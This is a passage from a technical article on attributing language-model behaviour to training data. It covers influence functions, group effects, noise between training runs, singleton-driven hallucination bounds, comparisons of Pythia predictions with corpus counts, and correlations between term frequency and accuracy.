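With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.7, this is again 0.0003, which is small compared with chance variation in the corpus. If the documents are a random sample from a much larger supply of similar text, the share of "blue" varies between samples with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 0.0145, which is 48 times the effect of one document. Deleting about 46 "blue" documents would lower the probability by one standard deviation.

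| Occurrences of the phrase | Effect of deleting one "blue" document | Sampling noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0145 | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000003 | 0.00046 | 1,528 |

A single document's effect shrinks in proportion to *n*, but the noise shrinks only in proportion to the square root of *n*, so the effect becomes smaller relative to the noise as a phrase becomes more common. Web pages often copy one another, which makes the real noise larger than this formula implies.

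The effect of one document is still meaningful, because the counting model is deterministic for a given corpus and the figure of 0.0003 is exact. But a second crawl of the web would contain different pages but nearly the same proportion. A model trained on it would behave almost identically to the first, and a list of pages from the first crawl would not explain the similarity.

### When every single effect is zero

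So far the behaviour has been a probability, which shifts slightly whenever a document is removed. Users see words, however, and a program may print only the most probable one. With 700 documents for "blue" and 300 for "green", it prints "blue". Deleting any one document doesn't change that, so every leave-one-out effect is exactly zero. These effects sum to zero, even though deleting all 700 "blue" documents would make the program print "green" every time. An influence function would not help either, because a tiny change in a document's weight doesn't change the printed word.

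The sum can also be far too large. Suppose the corpus has 501 "blue" documents and 500 "green" ones, and the program prints "green" in a tie. Deleting any one "blue" document then produces a tie and changes the output. The 501 individual effects are 1 each and add up to 501, but deleting the whole group still changes just one word. A "blue" document's score thus depends on how many other documents of each kind there are, even if its own text stays the same.

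Attribution methods usually avoid such jumps by measuring a smooth quantity such as the log-probability. They add up individual documents' scores to estimate the effect of a group. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared these sums with the effects measured by retraining on a range of datasets. The sums correlated surprisingly well with the true group effects but could be far off in size. They also showed theoretically that the correlation need not hold in general.

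The error has a definite source, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. Changes along the straight line that the influence formula uses add up, but the true effects of retraining need not. Heo and colleagues therefore keep the next term of the expansion. If *u* is the sum of the parameter shifts that the group's members cause, and *f* is a penalty such as −log *p*, the estimated effect of deleting the group is

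(1/*N*) ∇*f*ᵀ*u* + (1/2*N*²) *u*ᵀ*H*_f *u*

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *H*_f describes how *f* curves. Multiplying out the second term gives one number for every pair of examples. When *f* curves upwards, this number is positive if the two examples push the model in similar directions and negative if they push in opposite directions.

In the toy corpus, deleting 400 "blue" documents raises the penalty on "blue" by 0.336. The ordinary sum predicts an increase of 0.171, and the extra term raises that prediction to 0.206, which closes only a fifth of the gap. The formula still treats the shift in the parameters as linear, which is inaccurate for a deletion as large as 400 documents out of 1,000. On six combinations of dataset and small classifier, Heo and colleagues found that the extra term brought the ranking of groups substantially closer to the results of retraining.

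### Chance in training

Unlike counting models, neural networks start training from random parameters and process the data in random order, so two runs on the same corpus produce different models. If a model trained with a document differs from one trained without it, the document may not have caused the difference.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues respond to this problem in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) by changing what attribution should predict. In their framework, a corpus determines a probability distribution over trained models, and each training run draws one model from it. An example's influence is the difference between the distributions of some measurement with and without that example. One can compare the means, the variances, or the whole distributions. For instance, an example might leave the average answer unchanged but make the answers vary more between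 runs.

"Distributional" in the framework's name refers to the distribution of models across training runs, not of words in the corpus. The framework assigns influence to particular examples or sets of examples, so it is not a form of statistical attribution.

In one experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network on data about concrete and measured the effects of deleting single examples. The measurements varied so much more between runs than between deletions that the predicted and actual effects were almost uncorrelated. Averaging over a very large number of runs revealed small differences in the means, which their method predicted. Deleting a single example therefore did have an effect, but it was too small to detect by comparing one pair of runs.

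The number of training runs needed can be prohibitive. Suppose a probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and one document changes its mean by 0.0003. It takes about 8,900 independent runs with the document, and as many without it, for the difference to reach twice its standard error. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a faster attribution method, includes a leave-one-out test on GPT2-small, a small, old language model. The test took 2,550 training runs, even with only 50 deleted examples and 1,024 training sequences.

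Even when the random choices are fixed, deleting one example can shift when every later example enters training, and small differences can grow until the run ends in a quite different model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions cannot predict such changes in a single run and are better at predicting how the distribution of trained models changes. They also prove that, under certain conditions, differentiating through the whole training process leads to the influence formula in the long run, apart from parameter changes in directions where the penalty is flat. Unlike the classical derivation, their proof does not assume that the penalty has a single lowest point.

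Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take the opposite view. They split the average squared error of an attribution method into two parts:

average of (estimate − outcome)² = (estimate − mean outcome)² + variance of the outcome

A better method can reduce the first part but not the second, which comes from chance in training that no method can attribute to data. Fixing the starting parameters and the data order makes the second part zero and makes the effect of a deletion on one specific model well defined. Their method then differentiates through every step of training to compute the exact derivative of the model's output with respect to each example's weight.

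One attribution method predicted how deleting random sets of 1% of the fine-tuning examples would affect the losses of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The result requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to changes in the weights, and many standard procedures must be modified first. The deletions were also random, so they left most proportions in the data nearly unchanged. Still, the result shows that chance in training is not a complete argument against attributing behaviour to examples.

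### Short strings that determine long ones

Izzo cites a theorem about string length as previous work suggesting that some behaviours come from aggregate statistics rather than individual data points. The theorem is from *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025). A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models, and length generalisation is its ability to handle inputs longer than any in its training data.

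They study idealised transformers that accept inputs of any length. If two of these, *f* and *g*, differ by at most ε on every string up to some length *N*, then they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on strings of any length. So if *g* is the correct function, a model that fits it on all short strings must also fit it on long ones.

The proof constructs a short stand-in *z* for any long string *x*. Suppose the output depends only on how many 0s and 1s the input contains in relation to each other. A string with 600,000 zeros and 400,000 ones then has the same output as a string with six zeros and four ones. In general, Izzo and colleagues choose *z* so that both transformers treat it almost like *x*, and the result follows from three small differences:

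|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*)| + |*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)| + |*g*(*z*) − *g*(*x*)|

The first and last are small by construction, and the middle one is small because *z* is short.

The preserved quantities, which Izzo and colleagues call "sufficient statistics", are frequencies of tokens within one input string, not counts over a training corpus. The theorem also starts from two functions that already agree on every short string, so it does not address which training examples produced the agreement or what would happen if one were missing.

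The link to aggregate statistics is therefore an interpretation, though a reasonable one. No training example contains the long string, and agreement across the whole range of shorter strings determines the output, so a list of a few examples would be an odd explanation. However, the theorem doesn't rule out that some strings matter much more than others. A follow-up, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), is subtitled "A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones".

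The numbers are also far from those used in practice. For one-layer transformers, the bound on *N* grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size, and for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens this factor alone is about 10²⁸. The accompanying experiments used one or two layers and artificial tasks. Errors levelled off on long inputs, and did so at a lower level when the training strings were longer. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves a similar bound for any number of layers, but that bound also concerns functions rather than data.

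### Facts that occur once

For a fact that only one document states, such as the village's founding year, the statistic and the document are the same explanation.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links the share of such facts, called singletons, in the training data to the rate at which a model hallucinates, meaning that it produces plausible falsehoods. The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose each of *n* documents states one fact at random, and a particular fact has probability *q*. The fact never appears with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so it contributes *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ to the expected probability that the next document states a new fact. It appears exactly once with probability *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹, so it contributes *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected share of singletons. For a rare fact, the two contributions are almost equal. When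 these contributions are summed over all facts, the share of singletons in the corpus estimates the probability that the next document states a fact the corpus lacks.

A calibrated model's probabilities match the actual frequencies on average, so it must give unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in new text. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, nothing in the corpus distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are 364 wrong dates for every person. The model therefore gives nearly all of that probability to false statements.

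Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of singletons, *E* the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* the number of training examples and δ the miscalibration. If 20% of a billion birthday examples are singletons, the two middle terms take away about half a percentage point each, and a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 19% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound is uninformative.

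A model's correct and invented answers can therefore need different explanations. If a model gives a correct date that appears in only one obituary, that obituary explains the answer. But a date it invents for somebody else may not appear in any document. The rate of such inventions depends on the share of singletons, which changes by a billionth when one obituary is deleted from a billion examples.

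The bound applies only to models straight after pretraining, and later training can reduce hallucination while making calibration worse. It also applies only to facts without a pattern, which excludes comparisons such as 572 < 120,523 because they follow a rule that a model can learn. *Innovation* (2026) adds that Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough compared with the set of unseen statements. Singletons also don't account for all hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, notes that models have often invented book and article titles, even though real titles usually appear in several places. It suggests that neural networks may be worse than a database at storing titles.

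Other researchers have since changed the quantities in the bound. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes reducing hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it concentrates on facts it has learned well. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, question the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science some are more plausible than others, and the probability a model spreads over unseen statements may produce correct discoveries as well as hallucinations. When they raised the share of singletons in training sets on materials and DNA sequences, the models made more discoveries, which suggests that the share itself has a causal effect.

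### The bookkeeping objection

One may object that a statistical attribution is merely the sum of document-level attributions, since a count is a sum with one term for each document. On this view, if 700 documents make "blue" likely, each deserves 1/700 of the credit.

The objection is right about the count, and for some behaviours that is enough. If a behaviour rises by the same amount with every additional document, the individual effects add up to the group effect, so either description can be converted into the other. Ilyas and Engstrom's results suggest that the effects of small random deletions can be nearly additive even in a language model.

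But a behaviour is usually not proportional to a count. It may depend on a ratio or switch at a threshold, and then the effect of one document depends on the others. In the earlier case of fifty documents stating Marie Curie's birthplace, each document had an effect of zero, so their separate effects sum to zero, even though removing all fifty would lose the fact. Documents can also reinforce one another. For a simple classifier, Heo and colleagues prove that adding two similar examples with different labels helps more than the sum of their separate effects, because together they locate the boundary.

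A defender of the objection could repair the sum with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a member's effect over every order in which the members of a group could be added. Each of the fifty documents would receive a fiftieth, and the shares would add up correctly. But calculating a share requires knowing that there are fifty such documents, and because the shares are all equal, that count is the only information they contain.

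Interactions also limit how researchers can test document-level methods. *Under the Influence* evaluates influence functions by removing all the training text that shows a property, such as a grammatical construction. This test only works if the model learns the property from examples that show it. If the model instead builds the property by combining many examples that lack it, removing a set of examples can't isolate its source. *Under the Influence* therefore tests properties that plausibly depend on specific examples.

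## Comparing a model's predictions with counts from its corpus

Real networks only partly reproduce the ENTD, but anyone with a model and its training corpus can measure how close the model comes. They can give the model a phrase from the corpus and compare its next-token probabilities with the fraction of times each token follows that phrase in the corpus.

### A sample of 83,963 phrases

Izzo compared predictions with corpus counts for the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the Pile, a large public text corpus, and each made about 300 billion predictions during training. Izzo used a suffix array to get the counts.

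A random sample of phrases would consist almost entirely of phrases with a single known continuation, because long strings seldom recur and about 99% of the contexts in training have more than 20 tokens. Izzo therefore grouped phrases by length, from 1 to 64 tokens, and by number of occurrences, from fewer than ten to more than a million, and took the same number from each combination where the corpus had enough. The resulting sample gives a broad view of the model's behaviour, but its percentages cannot be read as percentages of ordinary text.

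Izzo measured disagreement by the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ᵥ − *q*ᵥ|

Here *p*ᵥ is token *v*'s share of the corpus and *q*ᵥ is the probability the model gives it. If "blue" occurs 700 times in the corpus and "green" 300 times, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no token in common.

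For 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056, which is almost perfect agreement. In all but the smallest models, a distance near zero was the most common result, and agreement generally improved with model size and further training. The other phrases ranged over the whole scale, with a second, smaller cluster close to 1. Four examples from the 12-billion-parameter model show the variety:

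| Phrase | Occurrences | Distance | Entropy of the ENTD | Entropy of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ref-type="supplementary-` | 6,402,143 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| `-type="table-fn` | 5,380,615 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| `@Expose private String` | 14,151 | 0.79 | 5.74 | 6.91 |
| "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.15 |

An entropy of *H* represents the same uncertainty as a choice among *e*ᴴ equally likely tokens. The first phrase is markup code that always continues the same way. The second has more than one continuation, with the same entropy as a 78-to-22 split between two tokens, and the model reproduces their proportions almost exactly. So agreement is not limited to phrases with a single memorised continuation.

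### Rare phrases

The last phrase in the table fits badly because its count is unreliable. If a phrase occurs once, followed by token *c*, the ENTD gives *c* a probability of 1 and the distance is 1 − *q*_c. Hundreds of words could reasonably follow "challenges, like", so even a perfect model of English would give the observed one little probability, and the distance would be near 1.

Rare phrases make up much of the cluster near 1. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the worst-fitting tenth of the sample had a median of 2 occurrences, against 3,573 for the whole sample. But only 17% of the sample had fewer than ten occurrences, so unreliable counts can't explain most of the disagreement.

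### Position in the training window

If the models' predictions depended on where a phrase stood in its training window, they should agree best with counts taken only at the start of a window. Izzo measured how far the predictions were from these counts and from counts taken one token later and 1,024 tokens later, in the middle of the window. The three distances were nearly identical, so position explains very little.

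To check that the test could detect an effect of position, Izzo trained a model for 1,000 steps on just two batches of text. This time, a shift of one token increased the distance noticeably, and a shift of 1,024 tokens brought the median close to the maximum.

Position also matters for memorised passages. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models on a mixture of web text and book passages, repeating some of the passages up to 128 times. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage it had seen 128 times, their 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of 500 passages. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt came from slightly further into the passage. Each passage filled a whole window, so it had the same position at every repetition, much like the text in Izzo's two batches. Common phrases turn up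 anywhere in a window, which probably explains why position matters so little for them.

### The softmax bottleneck

A model's last layer could also limit how well it fits the counts. The network summarises the context in *d* numbers, 2,560 of them in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each token has its own list of *d* numbers, and its score is the dot product of the two lists. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, far more than *d*, so the scores can't all vary independently. In a table with one row of scores per context, every row is a weighted sum of the same *d* rows. Researchers call this restriction the softmax bottleneck.

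To test it, Izzo kept the form of the last layer but replaced the rest of the network with a list of 2,560 numbers for each phrase, adjusted directly to fit the ENTDs. The resulting predictions were far closer to the counts than those of any trained model, including the largest. The last layer therefore allows a much better fit, at least on this sample. A real network has to use the same token lists for billions of contexts, and Izzo leaves open whether the fit would be as good with many more phrases.

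An earlier study, *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024), also found that the last layer was not a major limit for wider models, though it could hurt narrow ones. But a network may be unable to learn a solution that its last layer could represent. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, note that the training signal has to pass backwards through the same layer. They found that the signal lost 95–99% of its size there in several model families, including Pythia.

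They also invented a trivial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this language with any number of symbols. But when the language had 131,072 symbols, their model failed to learn it at every learning rate they tried, even though each symbol occurred about 300 times. This could help explain why real models miss the fit that Izzo found, but nobody has tested that directly.

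### Differences between training runs

Some of the disagreement might be noise from training. The PolyPythia models repeat the training of the smaller Pythia models with different random choices, so Izzo could compare runs with each other as well as with the ENTD. At 70 million parameters, two runs differed from each other more, on average, than they differed from the counts. For the two larger models in the comparison, the runs were closer to each other than to the counts. Much of the remaining disagreement therefore recurs from run to run.

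Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar effect of size in models of 14 to 410 million parameters. Larger models trained with different seeds slowly became more alike late in training, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. The models agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". On infrequent tokens they ended training further apart than at the start, when every model spread its predictions almost evenly over the vocabulary.

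### Frequent phrases with many continuations

One would expect a model to fit a phrase well after seeing it 10,000 times or more. Many such phrases do fit, but others don't, and the difference depends largely on how many continuations they have. Among phrases with at least 10,000 occurrences, the rank correlation between the entropy of the ENTD and the distance was +0.81 for the 12-billion-parameter model. (A rank correlation of +1 would mean that the two put the phrases in exactly the same order.)

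The phrase `@Expose private String` comes from computer code and precedes a variable name. In the corpus, the next token is about as uncertain as a choice among 310 equally likely options, but the model's prediction is as spread out as a choice among about 1,000. Sampling noise can't account for this difference. If 310 options were equally likely, chance variation over 14,151 occurrences would produce a distance of about 0.4 × √(310/14,151), or 0.06, but the measured distance was 0.79. Copied files and rare names would increase the noise, but hardly by a factor of thirteen.

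Other work suggests that such distributions are hard for transformers to learn. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers can represent any n-gram model but do worse than simple counting when the next-symbol probabilities are arbitrary. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) finds that more ambiguous distributions amplify the noise from individual tokens and take more training steps to fit.

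Among frequent phrases with high entropy, the distance between the model's predictions and the corpus counts tended to be smaller for longer phrases (rank correlation −0.70). Izzo suggests that a longer input may allow a transformer to express a wider range of distributions.

Presenting the phrases without their usual context could also contribute to the mismatch between predictions and counts. In training, `@Expose private String` almost always appears in the middle of a program, where earlier lines suggest likely names. In the comparison, the model is given the phrase alone and would have to average over all the programs that contain it, which training rarely requires. A longer phrase restores some of the missing context. If a phrase always continues in the same way, the missing context makes no difference, which would explain why predictions for low-entropy phrases match the counts so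 well.

An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained one transformer normally and another that could see only one previous token. The second model's predictions of what follows a single token were much closer to the corpus counts. Nguyen concludes that the surrounding text in normal training makes a model learn these simple counts less well. But the models were small, and nobody has repeated the experiment with Izzo's phrases.

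### Rules that ignore part of the context

Most text that people give a model does not occur in its corpus, so there is no ENTD to compare with. Nguyen's main experiment therefore uses counts for parts of the context. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens, and for each one it either requires that exact token, accepts any token in its place, or leaves the place out. The rule then predicts the token that most often follows the resulting pattern in the corpus. These choices give 378 different rules.

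For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. In one story, the text up to that point was "Roxy loved to". The best rule looked for any word followed by "loved to", and both the rule and the model predicted "play". (The story continued with "climb".)

On texts new to the models, the best rule's most likely token matched the model's in 79% of cases for a 160-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and in 68% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. But Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction, and some of the 378 rules will agree by luck. A single fixed rule, which uses the longest recent phrase found in the corpus, agreed in only 57% and 44% of cases. The full distributions matched less well than the top tokens. On Wikipedia, the average total variation distance between the model's predictions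 and the best rule's was 0.39. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because nothing in the method predicts which rule will fit.

Nguyen compared five training runs on the same stories in different orders. When the runs gave similar predictions for a phrase, some rule usually described those predictions well, even if the phrase was rare. A phrase's frequency was a less reliable sign that a rule would fit, because some common phrases got different predictions from different runs.

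Using a fixed formula avoids the problem of choosing rules afterwards. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) predicted the log-probability that a model gives a word from three quantities: the word's frequency, its probability after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. They tested the formula on sentences that did not occur in the models' training data. The formula fit best early in training, when it explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. After that peak the fit declined, most in the largest Pythia models, but the formula still explained at least half of the variation. Simple counts seem to account for less of these models' behaviour as the models improve.

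### Which year does the model take to be current?

Counts can also explain behaviour that people would recognise without studying probabilities. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" or "In 2040 there" and checked whether the next word was past tense ("was" or "were") or present or future tense ("is", "are" or "will"). They defined a model's current year as the first year for which the present and future words were more probable than the past ones. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, this year differed from the last year of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

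To find out where this year comes from, they counted years and tenses in part of OLMo 2's corpus. One count covered only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. A looser count covered sentences in which "in [year]" and one of the verbs appeared anywhere. OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, a large one on general web text and a smaller one on selected material, and each stage gives its own answer:

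| Source of the year | After or in stage 1 | After or in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact phrase count | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence count | 2017 | 2023 |

Both models and both counts moved to a later year in the second stage. The counts also predicted the models' tense probabilities better than a baseline that used the overall share of each tense regardless of year. No single document could plausibly produce this pattern, because it is a year-by-year fall in the proportion of past-tense verbs.

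Still, the two counts differ by three years in the first stage, and neither matches the models exactly. The stages also differ in much more than their dates, so the fact that the counts and the models shift together is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the years would provide.

The same models follow pretraining counts when choosing a tense, but not when stating the year. When van Adrichem and colleagues had them complete sentences such as "The year is", the 1-billion-parameter model's average answer fell from 2015 after the first stage to 2011 after the second, while the most frequent year in the data rose from 2008 to 2010.

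The stated year settled only during fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, when it became 2023, the most frequent year in those examples. Van Adrichem and colleagues then shifted all the years in the fine-tuning data by a fixed amount and trained eight new models. The stated year moved to within one year of the target in every model, but the year implied by verb tense reached the target in only one. This is causal evidence that the fine-tuning data determines the stated year. The evidence linking the year implied by tense to pretraining counts still rests on comparison alone.

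### What agreement with a count leaves open

Izzo's strict comparison covers only phrases that occur in the corpus. Rules such as Nguyen's extend the comparison to new text, but Izzo avoids them because training does not push a model towards their predictions as it does towards the ENTD. Neither kind of count can represent a pattern that exists only in the prompt. For example, when a prompt begins to repeat a random string of tokens, a model can continue the repetition even if the corpus contains nothing like it.

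The comparison also covers only one token, whereas people use models to write whole answers. A program that wrote text from the full table of ENTDs would soon reach a string that occurs only once in the corpus, and from then on it would copy that document word for word. Real models usually write something new. Close agreement on the next token after a common phrase is therefore weak evidence about how a model writes an answer several paragraphs long.

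Even when a prediction matches a count, the count may not have caused the prediction. Izzo found that the model predicted fairly well the only recorded continuation of some rare phrases, such as lines from error reports in computer code. These phrases were too rare for the model to have memorised them, so the predictions must have come largely from similar text. Removing one of the phrases from the corpus would reduce its count to zero but might hardly change the prediction.

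Michaelov and colleagues repeated their analysis with counts from a corpus the model had not been trained on, and the fit barely changed. Two large collections of English have similar word frequencies, so a model's predictions can match the counts from either. The match shows that the model has learned common patterns of English, but not which texts or counts it learned them from.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) identifies parameters that are both necessary and sufficient for a model to predict a token from the one before it. This is evidence that the model computes something like a table of word pairs, rather than matching one by coincidence. But it doesn't show how the predictions would change if the pairs had different frequencies in the corpus. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence, but researchers seldom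 make them at a realistic scale because of the cost.

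## Correlations between how often something appears and how a model handles it

Researchers can test whole answers as well as next-token predictions, by checking whether a model is right more often about things its corpus mentions more often. The test works even for answers that appear nowhere in the corpus. But common things differ from rare ones in many other ways, so a correlation between frequency and accuracy is only a first clue about causes.

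### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether a model calculates better with numbers that are common in its training data. They used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and two smaller GPT-Neo models, all trained on the Pile. They counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile, then asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", usually after showing them a few solved examples. The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50.

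Razeghi and colleagues defined the performance gap as accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. When they instead ranked questions by how often the first number occurred within five words of the correct answer, the gap was 89.9 points. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the training data.

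The gap was smaller for addition, at 16.8 points with overall accuracy of 88.2%. For converting decades into years, it disappeared once accuracy reached 99.6%. The model may have learned the rule of adding a zero to the end of the number. But the gap also has to be close to zero when a model gets nearly everything right, so this measure can't detect an effect of frequency in a model that has mastered the task.

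Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, and 20 × 7 is easier than 83 × 7 by almost any method. This may account for part of the accuracy gap, but it hardly explains why GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23.

### Questions about common and rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did the same for trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used a program to label the people, places and other entities in 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks.

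BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the corpus had ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it had 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version.

The count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues checked one document for each of 300 questions by hand, and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Like the word frequencies that Michaelov and colleagues used, the counts differ little from one large corpus to another. Rank correlations between the counts from four collections of mostly web text ranged from 0.94 to 0.97.

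For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Extrapolating from this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy. This is nearly six million times the size of the largest model they measured, and it assumes that only size changes. Adding three Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt worked much better. It improved GPT-Neo models at every level of frequency, and most of all on rare facts. The correlation therefore mainly concerns recall from training, since the same model can often answer a question about a rare fact when the prompt contains the relevant text.

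Rare facts remain a research problem. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the ways models lose or distort rare facts. *RPDR* (2026), which presents a method for answering questions about rare entities, notes that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones.

### Answers that are improbable text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer, such as decoding a cipher. They reasoned that this would happen because the models are trained to predict probable text. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was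 an improbable one. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times as common in internet text as one that shifts each by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the common cipher. Given the same sentence in the rare cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

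These errors would be hard to attribute to single documents, because a sentence's probability depends on general patterns of English found across the whole corpus, and the sentence itself may not appear in any document. However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training corpus, so McCoy and colleagues could not compare the model's accuracy with counts from that corpus.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem in hidden text before answering. o1 did much better than the earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

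The model o1 scored about equally on the common and rare versions of five tasks, but many of these scores were close to 100%, which left little room for task frequency to make a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

When forming acronyms, o1 was right in 100% of cases with the first letter of each word and 99.9% with the second letter, but it used far more tokens of hidden text for the second, rarer task. The same happened with the ciphers, while the length hardly differed in the other three tasks. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a component that runs code could avoid the problem, because running code involves no judgement of probability. They tested a September 2024 version of o1, so its error rates do not describe current models.

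### How much training text lies near a question

Many questions have no name or number to count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore measured how much of the training text resembles a question in meaning. They used an embedding model, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. A classic statistical method, kernel density estimation, then adds up a contribution from each of the *n* training texts:

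density(*q*) = (1/*n*) Σ *K*(*d*ᵢ)

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance from the question *q* to training text *i*, and the kernel *K* shrinks as the distance grows. A common choice is *K*(*d*) = exp(−*d*²/2*h*²), where the bandwidth *h* determines how quickly it shrinks. With *h* = 0.1, a text at distance 0.1 contributes 0.61, and a text at distance 0.5 contributes about 0.000004. The kernel therefore gives each text a degree of relevance, whereas a co-occurrence count treats every document as either relevant or not.

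In their first experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues deliberately raised the density. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-4 Turbo reword each one three times. They mixed rewordings, exact copies or both into about 100,000 other training questions and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mixture. Accuracy on the chosen questions rose with the number of rewordings. In their regression, an exact copy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9. The density predicted these gains, even though its calculation uses neither the model nor the correct answers. Because the experimenters added the text themselves, the result is causal evidence, but it concerns near-copies of test questions, which are unusual in an ordinary corpus.

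Their second experiment used the natural variation in a pretraining corpus. They cut a deduplicated version of the Pile into 3.5 billion overlapping segments of 50 words and measured how well a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters predicted 10,000 of them. Summing the contributions of all the segments each time would have taken too long, so they calculated those of the 1,000 nearest segments exactly and estimated the rest from a random sample of 10,000.

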